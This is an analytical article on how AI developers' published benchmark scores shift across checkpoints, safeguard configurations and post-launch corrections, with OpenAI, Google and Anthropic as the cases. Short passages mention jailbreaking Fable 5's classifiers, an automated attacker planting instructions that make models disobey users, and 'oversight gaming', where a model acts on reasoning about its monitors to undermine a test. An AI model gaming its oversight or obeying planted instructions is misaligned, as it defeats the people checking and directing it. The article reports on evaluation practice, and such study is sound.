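Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, posted that o1 was worse than o1-preview in many ways by OpenAI's own benchmarks. An OpenAI employee who posts as "Roon" replied that OpenAI had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint, which was worse at following instructions. He said the o1 that customers received was "better than the preview in every meaningful way", and that he wasn't sure why OpenAI hadn't communicated this better.

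OpenAI disclosed in one easily missed sentence, at the start of the card's part on severe risks, that the model it tested there was "near-final". It had also measured o1-preview again for the new card, using the version that customers had. The card therefore compared the released version of o1-preview with a version of o1 that was not yet final.

The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, objected that OpenAI had labelled the results "o1" but published them alongside a different version of o1. He thought this mattered most for the danger tests, because a weaker checkpoint could pass tests that the released model would fail. Roon replied that OpenAI had to write cards more often because progress was so fast, and that these tests were meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to show off its abilities. But test results for one model are weak evidence that a stronger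 one is safe. thezvi added that OpenAI calls its danger scores a lower bound on what a model can do, while a decision to release needs an upper bound. He wrote to OpenAI on December 11 and had received no substantive reply two days later.

On December 19, OpenAI added a section to the card naming two checkpoints. It had used "o1-dec5-release", the version it launched, to test refusals, jailbreaks, hallucinations and bias, and to study the model's reasoning. It had used "o1-near-final-checkpoint" for outside red teaming and to test for severe risks.

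The new section shows that thezvi was right about the danger tests but wrong about some of the others. He had attributed o1's lack of improvement in refusing harmful requests to the old checkpoint, but those results came from the released model. On the harder set of requests, the released o1 scored 0.92 for safe responses, compared with 0.934 for o1-preview. Roon's claim was also too broad, though the difference between these scores is small. Elsewhere, the released model did much better. It correctly answered 96% of questions designed to tempt a model into assuming a stereotype, compared with 63% for o1-preview.

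OpenAI argued that the danger tests still applied to the release because the underlying model was the same and it had only improved how the model followed instructions and formats. But OpenAI had attributed o1's lower hacking scores largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions, so the released o1 would probably have done better on those challenges. A change in the rating is less likely, because OpenAI had also rated o1-preview Low for cybersecurity, and the release could have matched it without leaving that category. Rerunning the tests would have settled the question, but the amended card still contains the near-final results.

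By then the card was out of date in another way, because OpenAI had launched an improved o1 on December 17, two days before it named the checkpoints. A footnote excludes that version from the card. The update may have affected o1's scores in later cards. On PersonQA, a test of facts about people, OpenAI originally reported an accuracy of 0.55 and a hallucination rate of 0.20 for o1. In the o3 card, it reported 0.47 and 0.16. Both figures could have fallen because the updated o1 tried to answer fewer questions, or because the test changed.

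OpenAI's next card, the *o3-mini System Card*, was clearer and names the near-final and launched checkpoints near the beginning. Only red teaming and two persuasion tests with human judges used the near-final checkpoint. The card also warns that comparison values for models already on sale come from their latest versions. Developers still give outside testers unfinished models, as OpenAI did with Apollo Research and Astra, partly because those testers need time before launch.

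### Three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro

The scores of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went both down and up across three public versions before its general release in June 2025. Google released an experimental version on March 25, a preview on May 6 and a second preview on June 5.

The March and May figures below are from Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which shows both versions side by side. The June figures are from *Model Comparison* by LLM Stats, an outside site that collects published scores.

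| Benchmark | What it tests | March | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Writing code | 70.4% | 75.6% | – |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code | 74.0% | 76.5% | 82.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 63.8% | 63.2% | 67.2% |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 86.7% | 83.0% | 88.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 84.0% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 18.8% | 17.8% | 21.6% |
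| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 52.9% | 50.8% | 54.0% |
| MMMU | Reasoning about images | 81.7% | 79.6% | 82.0% |
| Vibe-Eval | Understanding images | 69.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% |
| Global MMLU Lite | Knowledge in many languages | 89.8% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| MRCR, 128,000 tokens | Finding details in long texts | 94.5% | 93.0% | – |
| MRCR, 1 million tokens | Finding details in very long texts | 83.1% | 82.9% | – |

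Between March and May, two scores rose and ten fell. Google described the two versions as similar across a range of abilities, with a significant improvement in code. That is a fair summary of the larger changes, since most of the ten drops were about two points or less. But customers who used the model to read images or solve mathematics problems had some reason to prefer the March version. The gain in coding was uneven, because the score on SWE-bench Verified fell slightly.

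All nine June scores are higher than those for May, and all but Vibe-Eval and Global MMLU Lite are also higher than those for March. But LLM Stats took these nine from a list of benchmarks on which the June version did better, so any lower scores would be missing. The June score for long texts couldn't be compared anyway, because Google appears to have switched to a harder version of MRCR, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro From 0506 to 0605*.

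Outside measurements of the June version were mixed. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (Jun 2025)* gives it 146 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 42 benchmarks, compared with Epoch AI's score of 141 for the May version. On LiveBench, another collection of tests, the model fell from fourth place to below several rivals it had beaten in May. Google instead advertised a 24-point gain on LMArena, where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. 9to5Google (2025) reports the new score as 1470. Some users complained that the June version flattered them, which may be connected to the LMArena gain, since people who vote for the answer they like may well reward flattery.

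Customers had little time to choose between versions. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that companies could switch their existing applications from earlier versions to the June preview. Google was due to end support for the May preview on June 19, two weeks after the June preview's release. Any application that relied on something the May version did better would soon have lost that advantage.

The general release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to place in the table. The methods note in *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, an unofficial copy of the model's card, lists the preview and experimental versions as the ones Google tested. The card's scores therefore describe the released model accurately only if Google changed nothing important before the general release.

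The model names make it easy to confuse versions. LLM Stats compares "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 06-05" with "Gemini 2.5 Pro" and concludes that the preview significantly outperforms the other model. The figures it lists for "Gemini 2.5 Pro" are the same as Google's for the May preview, so the comparison is between two previews. A reader could easily conclude that Google had released a weaker model than it previewed, as OpenAI did with o3. Google had already changed the name of the March model, which was "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" in the first edition of the card. In May, Google renamed it "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" and used "Preview" for a new model.

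Google didn't repeat all of its safety tests for each version. For the May preview, it reran its automated tests of harmful content but skipped most tests of severe risks, including those on weapons, AI research and deception. Google sets an alert threshold well below each danger level. If a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests won't reach the danger level. The March version had triggered the alert for cyberattacks, so Google repeated some of the hacking tests in May. The May version solved 22 of the 48 challenges in the main set, up from 21 for the March version.

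Google's approach is easier to defend than OpenAI's treatment of o1, because Google published in the card which tests it had skipped and why, and it repeated the tests for hacking, where its alert had gone off. But the approach depends on small updates having small effects. The LiveCodeBench score rose five points in six weeks while ten other scores fell, so an update can change one ability much more than the rest. Google would notice such a jump in hacking, but it was relying on the buffer in the areas it skipped.

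## Restricted previews, safeguarded releases and updates under one name

A product's scores can change even when the weights stay the same, because safeguards determine which requests the model answers. Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, but when its classifiers detect certain subjects, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, can answer instead. Fable 5 therefore scores almost as well as Mythos 5 on some tests and about as well as Opus 4.8 on others. OpenAI, by contrast, uses the name GPT-5.6 Sol for two models, whose published scores on one health benchmark differ by 6.5 points.

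### Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are three names for two models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners only, and in June it introduced a new model in two configurations. Vetted partners who defend critical software get Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. Everyone else gets Fable 5, which has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another).

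Fable 5, the public release, therefore differs from Mythos Preview in both its model and its safeguards. Comparing both with Mythos 5 helps separate the effects of these changes. Mythos 5 differs from Mythos Preview mainly because of the new model, and from Fable 5 because of the safeguards.

The scores below are all from the June card. "Standard" means that Anthropic ran the new model at maximum effort and averaged five trials.

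| Benchmark | Settings | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software faults) | Standard | 77.8% | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | Standard | 93.9% | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | High effort, new harness | – | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | Up to 128,000 tokens per turn | 85.4% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
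| BrowseComp (web research) | One agent, up to 10 million tokens | 87.9% | 88.0% | – | 84.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | No tools | 56.8% | 59.0% | – | 49.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | With tools, up to 1 million tokens | 64.7% | 64.5% | – | 57.9% |
| RiemannBench (research mathematics) | No tools, four attempts per problem | 43.0% | 55.0% | – | 34.0% |
| BioMysteryBench, hard set | Standard | 29.6% | 46.1% | – | 40% |
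| HealthBench Professional | Standard | 64.7 | 66.0 | – | 56.9 |
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | Safeguards off, one attempt | 83.1% | 83.8% | – | 78.1% |
| Firefox 147 (building working exploits) | Safeguards off, 250 trials | 70.8% | 88.4% | – | 8.8% |

The Mythos 5 column gives scores for the model without the extra safeguards, and the Fable 5 column gives scores for the product with them on, including the switch to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's summary table has scores for both configurations on only four benchmarks, the first four above. Anthropic reports only Mythos 5 scores for most science and mathematics tests, and only Fable 5 scores for office work and FrontierCode, a demanding coding benchmark.

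A company that buys Fable 5 for office work can look up the score of the product it will use, but a biologist can't, because the 46.1% on BioMysteryBench is Mythos 5's score. Anthropic says that Fable 5 performs much like Opus 4.8 when the classifiers trigger, so Fable 5 may score closer to 40%. Its score on HealthBench Professional is probably between 56.9 and 66.0, depending on how many clinicians' questions trigger the biology classifier.

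The gains from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 are uneven. The two models score nearly the same on computer use and web research, and Mythos Preview is slightly ahead on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. The largest gains are in building browser exploits, the harder biology questions and research mathematics. The mathematics test covers only 25 problems with four attempts each, so the 12-point gain is 12 more correct answers out of 100.

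The UK's AISI, which had also tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, found less progress in hacking than the Firefox result suggests. It judged that early checkpoints of Mythos 5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview overall. Both models completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview had also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, while Mythos 5 never did. The final Mythos 5 may perform differently from these early checkpoints.

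Some of Mythos Preview's scores also need care when compared with those in the April card. In a footnote, Anthropic attributes changes in the "Mythos OSWorld score" to a bug fix in the tool that lets the model zoom in on the screen and to an increase in the limit on tokens per turn from 16,000 to 128,000. The note presumably refers to Mythos Preview, since Mythos 5 had no earlier score to change. Anthropic also moved Terminal-Bench to a new harness because the old one had 2.7 times as many timeouts at the second-highest effort setting. It gives no score for Mythos Preview in the new harness.

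### What fallback does to a score

When one of Fable 5's classifiers triggers in Anthropic's own apps, the latest Opus model answers instead and the user gets a notice. Developers using Anthropic's main API get a refusal with a reason by default, but they can choose to have another model answer, which is called fallback.

With fallback on, a simple estimate of Fable 5's score is a weighted average, where *f* is the share of trials that switch to Opus 4.8:

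Fable 5 ≈ (1 − *f*) × Mythos 5 + *f* × Opus 4.8

On Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a safety refusal and continued with Opus 4.8. The formula predicts a score of 86.9%:

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 ≈ 86.9

Fable 5 actually scored 84.3%. If the trials without a switch went as well as Mythos 5's average, those with a switch succeeded only about 70% of the time. The tasks that trigger a security classifier may be harder for both models, or Opus 4.8 may have trouble finishing work that another model started. Chance could also explain much of a 2.6-point difference, since Anthropic's results for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 each come from 445 trials on 89 tasks.

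A developer who left fallback off would get a much lower score, about 69.6% if every flagged trial counted as a failure and the rest succeeded at Mythos 5's average rate. The same weights could therefore score 88%, 84% or 70% on Terminal-Bench, depending on the safeguards and whether fallback is on.

On hacking tests, *f* is close to 1. On ExploitBench, the test built on known Chrome flaws, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. Opus 4.8 would therefore handle most of the task in nearly every run. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5's performance on hacking tasks is "nearly identical to Opus 4.8" and publishes no separate hacking scores for Fable 5. In the Firefox row, Mythos 5, available to trusted partners, builds a working exploit in 88.4% of trials, while a Fable 5 customer should expect a rate near Opus 4.8's 8.8%.

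Even that comparison assumes that Opus 4.8 answers the requests Fable 5 blocks. Anthropic also built an automated attacker that tries to talk a model into completing short hacking tasks. It got Opus 4.8, with its usual safeguards, to complete 57% of the tasks, but got Fable 5 to complete only 5%. That gap would be hard to explain if Opus 4.8 had been answering the blocked requests, so a block probably ended the request in this test. The two results for Fable 5's hacking ability therefore appear to describe different products, only one of which includes Opus 4.8.

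The safeguards also affect work with no criminal purpose. In ProgramBench, a model must rebuild a program from its compiled file and documentation. A company might want to do this with old software whose source code it has lost. Anthropic reports no Fable 5 score because the hacking classifiers block this kind of task. Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93%, depending on how many working sessions it had. A near-final snapshot of Opus 4.8, not the released version, scored between 79% and 88%.

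The Mythos 5 column still matters for assessing danger, because an attacker who gets past the classifiers reaches the same weights. AISI's testers needed only a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. In a public contest, participants made about 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards and found only two jailbreaks, each for a single task. However, they could not automate their attacks through the API, as determined attackers might.

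A Fable 5 score can also become outdated without any new training. Anthropic says it made the classifiers broad so that it could launch sooner, and that it plans to make them more precise. If it succeeds, fewer harmless requests will go to Opus 4.8, and Fable 5's scores should rise. Anthropic changed one safeguard within two days of launch. It had at first handled requests about building frontier AI models by altering the model's capabilities while it was running, but by June 11 it was sending them to an Opus model instead. Two people testing Fable 5 on these tasks a few days apart could have got different results from the same weights.

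### GPT-5.6 Sol from preview to general release

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in two stages. On June 26, 2026, it announced a limited preview of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). The US government had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, according to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). OpenAI promised an updated card for the general release and published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on July 9.

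The card changed in those 13 days, but the main results did not. In both cards, Sol scores 55.5% on the virology questions, 48.0% on TroubleshootingBench, 96.7% on a set of hacking challenges and 60.5 on HealthBench Professional. The average length of its answers is also the same, at 3,228 characters. Answers vary between runs, so repeating the test would almost certainly have changed this average. OpenAI evidently reused the June results. The July card also contains a note about charts corrected on June 27, almost two weeks before the card was published.

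Identical scores therefore can't prove that the model stayed the same, because OpenAI could have changed the weights without repeating the tests. Still, the preview and the July release were more likely the same model. When OpenAI changed Sol in August, it published new results for the main tests and labelled the versions by month, and it had done neither in July.

The main additions in July are about safeguards and outside testing. OpenAI says that Sol's hacking safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledges that this can interfere with harmless use. In ChatGPT and Codex, users can choose to retry a blocked request on a less capable model, whereas Anthropic's apps switch automatically.

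Stricter blocking would not change many of the card's safety scores, because OpenAI ran its tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks without the system-level safeguards. Fable 5's scores do include the effect of blocking, so a reader who compares the two companies' products could be comparing OpenAI's model alone with Anthropic's model and safeguards together.

The July card also adds results from AISI. Sol completed the same simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. On expert-level hacking tasks, Sol scored 95% and GPT-5.5 scored 85%, each with a margin of error of about ten points or more. The June card had only OpenAI's own hacking tests and Irregular's, which had found Sol level with GPT-5.5 or slightly better, so AISI's results make the improvement look larger.

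### Two models called GPT-5.6 Sol

On August 6, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's model for quick answers, with new versions of Sol and Luna. Customers of Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) tells the versions apart by adding the month to the name. But the Astra card, published in September, lists a comparison model only as "gpt-5.6-sol", with no month.

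| Card | Name in the card | HealthBench Professional | Before length adjustment | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 | gpt-5.6-sol | 60.5 | 64.1 | 3,228 |
| July 9 | gpt-5.6-sol | 60.5 | 64.1 | 3,228 |
| August 6 | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 54.0 | 56.6 | 2,894 |
| September 3 (Astra) | gpt-5.6-sol | 60.5 | 64.1 | 3,228 |

Sol's score is 6.5 points higher in the September card than in the August card because the September card repeats the June result, not because Sol improved in a month. The matching score and answer length show that Astra's card compares Astra with the July version of Sol, not with the one that ChatGPT users had been getting since August.

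The length adjustment doesn't explain the gap. It lowered the score of the July version by 3.6 points and that of the August version, whose answers were shorter, by 2.6. Without it, the gap would be 7.5 points instead of 6.5.

The model and the reasoning effort could still explain the difference. OpenAI describes the August versions as distinct from the July ones, so the weights may well account for some of it. But OpenAI also used two effort levels for the August card, the lowest for safety tests and the maximum for capability tests. HealthBench Professional could have been run at either level, since OpenAI describes it as a test of both capability and safety, and the results table doesn't include the effort setting.

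Several clues point to low effort. OpenAI compares the August models with GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, which are models for quick answers. Luna's scores also fell, and by more than Sol's. The figures below are from before the length adjustment:

| Benchmark | Sol, July | Sol, August | Luna, July | Luna, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 64.1 | 56.6 | 59.8 | 46.8 |
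| HealthBench Hard | 31.1 | 27.1 | 31.4 | 24.9 |
| HealthBench | 55.6 | 52.1 | 55.4 | 50.7 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 94.6 |

Running both models at a lower effort setting would produce this pattern. The losses are largest on clinicians' questions, where extra reasoning could plausibly help, and close to zero on HealthBench Consensus, where both models already score about 95.

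OpenAI also ran the July and August versions of Sol at maximum effort on ProtocolQA, a set of 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols. The August version scored 44.14% and the July version 43.5%. If the August version were much weaker in general, it should have done worse here too. However, a test this small could miss a difference of several points, and results on laboratory protocols may not apply to clinical medicine. OpenAI's finding that the two versions performed alike in other intelligence tests also suggests that the August version is not much weaker in general.

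Lower effort is therefore the most likely main cause of the gap, but the published results don't prove it. OpenAI may also have tuned both August models for everyday conversation, which could lower their scores on difficult clinical questions. To settle this, OpenAI would have to run the July and August versions at the same effort and publish both scores.

The choice of comparison model also affects how large an improvement looks. In July, OpenAI reported that Sol scored 8.7 points higher than GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional. In August, it reported a gain of 15.6 points over GPT-5.5 Instant, although the August version scored lower than the July version. The August gain was larger because GPT-5.5 Instant scored only 38.4, compared with 51.8 for GPT-5.5.

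The comparison with Astra has the same problem. Astra's corrected score of 64.7 is 4.2 points above the July version of Sol and 10.7 points above the August version. The 4.2-point gap is probably the fairer comparison of the models, but a ChatGPT customer who had been using the August version for quick answers might notice a larger change. Plus and Pro subscribers can choose how much effort Sol uses, so the August version's published score of 54.0 may understate what they get at a higher setting.

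### New models in an old card

OpenAI gave the August models their own card, but it covered the smaller GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, in an appendix to the Astra card. It published that appendix on September 22, when the card was 19 days old. A week later, it added another appendix for "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra.

An appendix keeps related models in one place and avoids explaining the same tests twice, but the card can end up with results from two versions of a test. On the day OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and Luna, it also noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests. The main text still has Astra's original results, with a note about the change, and the appendix has Astra's results on the updated tests. A fair comparison between Astra and GPT-6 Sol on those tests has to use the appendix results for both models. Comparing GPT-6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Sol is harder, because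 the older model's results in the main text come from the earlier versions of the tests.

OpenAI also adds new results to the cards of models that are already on sale. On August 3, it added a test to the July card in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red tries to plant instructions that make the GPT-5.6 models disobey their users or developers. Three days later, ChatGPT switched to the August versions of Sol and Luna. The new result in the July card then applied to an older version of GPT-5.6 Sol than the one in ChatGPT, which had its own card.

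## How published scores are corrected after launch

Developers sometimes change scores they have already published. Some changes fix mistakes, while others replace one valid result with another from a different run or setting. OpenAI changed several benchmark scores in the launch post for GPT-6 Astra within two days of publishing it, and the post has no change log. The system card has one, but the entry that corrects benchmark scores leaves out the old values.

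### The launch post's first two days

OpenAI published its post with Astra's evaluation scores shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern Time on September 3, 2026, then withdrew it and put it back later that afternoon. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the page. Five copies made between 2:23 and 3:11 p.m. had the same hallucination rate for Astra. A copy from 5:20 p.m., when the public could load the page, had a different hallucination rate and changes to four other metrics. By the next evening, when the article came out, OpenAI had changed some of the numbers again.

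The last column of the table comes from a copy of OpenAI's post saved on September 5. A dash means the article gives no separate figure for September 4.

| Benchmark and model | First value, September 3 | Later value, September 3 | September 4 | September 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
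| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83.0% |
| ExploitBench, private version, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Coding, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | – | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6 | 58.1 | – | 58.1 |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 | 54.5 | 56.4 | – | 56.4 |

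The article doesn't name the coding benchmark, but 57.9% is Astra's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in the post.

Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6% throughout, but its lead over Fable 5.1 doubled from 9.8 points to 19.6 on launch day and was back at 9.8 by September 5. Similarly, Astra's hallucination rate was about a third of Sol's in the first version, about a fifth on launch evening and about a third again the next day.

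The article's figure of 83% for Fable 5.1 on September 4 is odd, because the post showed 87.8% a day later. OpenAI may have restored the score in two steps, or the article may have taken the number from the neighbouring column, where Sol's score was 83%.

Not all the changes helped Astra. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 received higher HealthBench scores, which reduced Astra's lead over both models, and those scores remained in place. Astra's lead over Sol on GeneBench Pro, a science benchmark, also shrank from 9.1 points to 4.8, a change that is not in Forlini's article. Vellum, a software company, had reported scores of 37.8% for Astra and 28.7% for Sol. It probably took them from the first version of the table, because its article also gives Fable 5.1's first-version score of 56.6 on HealthBench Professional. By September 5, the GeneBench Pro scores were 37.1% for Astra and 32.3% for Sol.

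TNW's conclusion that "the pattern runs mostly one way", in OpenAI's favour, reasonably describes the mathematics and hallucination scores on launch evening, but not the table two days later. By then, OpenAI had reversed the largest changes in Astra's favour, and most of the remaining changes made Astra's rivals or its predecessor look better. Still, many people read the post on launch evening, when Astra's lead in mathematics looked twice as large as it did before or afterwards.

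### Two benchmarks called ExploitBench

Other reports give Sol a much higher ExploitBench score than either figure in the table, such as the 78.5% in TNW's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). That score comes from the public benchmark, while the 5.5% and 11.5% come from OpenAI's private version, which has newer flaws. The launch post lists the two versions in separate rows. Astra scored 39.0% on the private one.

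Scores on the public version can also differ between documents. In the Astra card, OpenAI says it slightly updated the scoring metric to match the public leaderboard more closely and changed the software that runs the test. It says these changes "slightly" increase scores compared with those in the GPT-5.6 Sol card, but doesn't say by how much.

OpenAI's two explanations for Sol's private scores support opposite choices about which score to publish. The 11.5% is too high for the product on sale if customers can't buy the reasoning level behind it, while 5.5% is too low if the test's turn limit reduced Sol's score. OpenAI told Forlini that it might go back to 5.5%, and it had done so by September 5.

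Astra's 39.0% is about seven times Sol's lower score but only 3.4 times its higher score of 11.5%. OpenAI published both, with the lower score in the table and the higher one in a footnote, but it doesn't mention in the footnote that the table showed the higher score for part of the launch.

### Noise, fixes or a search for better numbers

OpenAI's spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have a few points of noise, and that the company had "made fixes" so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. OpenAI said it withdrew the post for a reason unrelated to the benchmarks. It had first blamed a fault in its publishing software, then an internet outage, and finally said it could not disclose the reason.

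Noise could easily account for a change from 57.7% to 57.9%. It is a weaker explanation for the hallucination rates, which returned to exactly 4.2% and 12.2%. Fresh runs would probably have produced slightly different numbers, so OpenAI more likely switched between results it already had. This is plausible because separate research teams calculate the scores for its launch posts and send them to a central team for publication.

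Fable 5.1's mathematics score fell by almost ten points, or four problems on this small test, which is more than "a few percentage points". According to Forlini, scores for other companies' models usually come from published leaderboards. If this score did, variation between OpenAI's own runs could not have changed it.

HealthBench Professional is an exception because OpenAI itself tested the Claude models on it. According to a footnote, OpenAI used an answer from Opus 5 when Fable 5.1 refused a question. This fallback could have raised Fable 5.1's score by 1.5 points. But Opus 5's score also rose, by 1.9 points, so OpenAI probably changed something else.

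Forlini raises the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions to get higher scores. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told her that a company can do this very quickly and that it is "better for their marketing". They also pointed out that the card omits the number of items in the hallucination benchmark. Without that number, an outsider can't tell whether the change from 4.2% to 2% is within normal variation.

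By September 5, OpenAI had restored the less flattering hallucination and mathematics results, so the scores on that date give little support to the idea that it reran tests after publication to improve Astra's position. The scores don't show how OpenAI chose between results before publication, when it replaced the ARC-AGI-3 score in the draft for journalists with a slightly higher one from another effort setting.

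Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, was less suspicious. He told Forlini that scores often move in the final hours before a launch because the checkpoint, settings, harness and grading are all still changing. His explanation fits the changes between the draft and the first version better than the later changes, because OpenAI had published a full set of results by the evening of September 3 and was still changing them the next day.

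Chen also wants companies that revise a score to report what changed in the test, so that researchers can interpret the new result. This would help even if every change to the Astra post was innocent, because readers who have only the archived copies can see that a score changed but can't tell whether OpenAI had found a mistake, chosen another valid run or copied the wrong figure.

### Different numbers in different languages

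OpenAI also publishes the launch post in translation, and the translations don't all have the same scores. In a Filipino copy stored on September 10, OpenAI lists Claude Fable 5 at 90.2% on FrontierMath Tier 4. The English copy from five days earlier has 87.8%. Astra's lead over that model is therefore 7.4 points in the Filipino copy and 9.8 in the English one.

The Dutch version, also stored on September 10, lists 87.8% for Fable 5 but has a different table of academic benchmarks. In that table, OpenAI compares Astra with Gemini 3.7 Flash, an older Google model than the Gemini 3.8 Flash in the English table. OpenAI also includes a row for the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, which is missing from the English table. Opus 5's score on GPQA Diamond is 93.2% in the Dutch table and 93.7% in the English one.

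OpenAI may have changed the English post between September 5 and 10, so the dates don't prove which figures are newer, but the two translations give different figures on the same date. Anyone who quotes one of these posts should note its language as well as its date, and a developer that corrects a score needs to correct it in every translation.

### The Astra card's change log

The system card is much easier to follow because OpenAI lists changes by date at the top and repeats some of the notices beside the affected results. In the September 22 entry, OpenAI says it revised Astra's HealthBench values "to correct for a misconfiguration in the previous evaluations". Anyone who used the earlier values can see that those values need checking.

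The notice doesn't include the old values. For HealthBench Professional, the best available substitute is the launch post, which lists 63.4 for Astra and the same 60.5 for Sol as the card. If the card also originally listed 63.4 for Astra, the correction to 64.7 raised Astra's score by 1.3 points and increased its lead over Sol from 2.9 points to 4.2.

The effect on the other HealthBench tests is unknown because the launch post has no scores for them. The correction could have changed the ranking on the original HealthBench, where Astra now scores 58.3 and both Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra score 57.0. If it also added 1.3 points there, Astra was previously tied with the two older models. OpenAI doesn't say whether the ranking changed.

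"Misconfiguration" is also too vague to show which other results might be wrong. OpenAI could have used the wrong effort setting, for example, or given the model the wrong instructions. If other Astra tests used the same configuration, their scores might need correcting too. OpenAI revised only Astra's values, so the fault presumably didn't affect the older models, but OpenAI doesn't confirm this in the notice.

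In one of two September 9 entries about what the results mean, OpenAI clarifies which alignment tests it built after Astra's training and adds that finding no failures in them "does not establish reliability across settings". That caveat applies to the test in which Astra never attacked a planted service. The result is still zero, but the card now puts more emphasis on how little it proves about Astra's behaviour elsewhere.

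The other entry concerns what OpenAI calls metagaming, when a model's written reasoning is about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. OpenAI rewrote this part of the card to distinguish such reasoning from "oversight gaming", in which the model also acts on the reasoning in a way that undermines the test. It added examples and removed a chart comparing results, "to reduce confusion". Readers can learn from the log that the chart existed, but they need an older copy of the card to see it.

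### Anthropic's corrections

Anthropic's change log for the Claude Mythos Preview system card is dated April 8, 2026, one day after the card was published. It has four entries, none of which changes a benchmark score. Anthropic corrected a misattributed quotation, an outdated account of Eleos AI Research's findings, and two typing errors in model names, and it clarified the name of an index.

Anthropic calculates its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the new name distinguishes it from the public leaderboard. Otherwise, a reader might compare Anthropic's internal figure for Mythos Preview with Epoch's figure for a rival model, although the two come from different versions of the index.

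A larger correction may have followed later. An anonymous wiki page, jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, mentions more changes on April 14 and lists a score of 66.2% for the older Claude Opus 4.6 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. A reader who copied results from Anthropic's card into an online forum on launch day listed 42.3% for Opus 4.6. If Anthropic revised this score, Mythos Preview's lead fell from 55.3 points to 31.4. The evidence is weak because neither source is official. The two scores may also come from different settings, since the wiki associates the 66.2% with an unlimited thinking budget.

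Anthropic made several corrections to the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 11, two days after publishing it. One correction entry changes the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench from "max effort" to "high effort". The entry includes both the old and new wording, so a customer who chose the more expensive setting because of this result can see what was wrong. Anthropic also changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three places. The numbers may have been right, but readers could have credited the results to the wrong configuration.

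A correction to a safety claim can matter more than a correction to a score. On April 10, Anthropic revised its separate risk report on Mythos Preview to clarify that its testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. It also clarified which datasets it had used. The tests didn't change, but readers of the first edition might have taken them as stronger evidence than they are that the whole system can withstand an attack.

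### What a correction notice should contain

A useful notice gives the old value, the new value, the cause, the date and the effect on the developer's conclusions. The corrections above have some of these details but never all of them:

| Correction | Old value | New value | Cause | Date | Effect on conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's HealthBench scores, system card | Missing | Given | "Misconfiguration" only | Given | Missing |
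| Astra's hallucination rate, launch post | Missing | Given | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Sol's private ExploitBench score, launch post | Given in footnote | Given | Turn limit | Missing | Missing |
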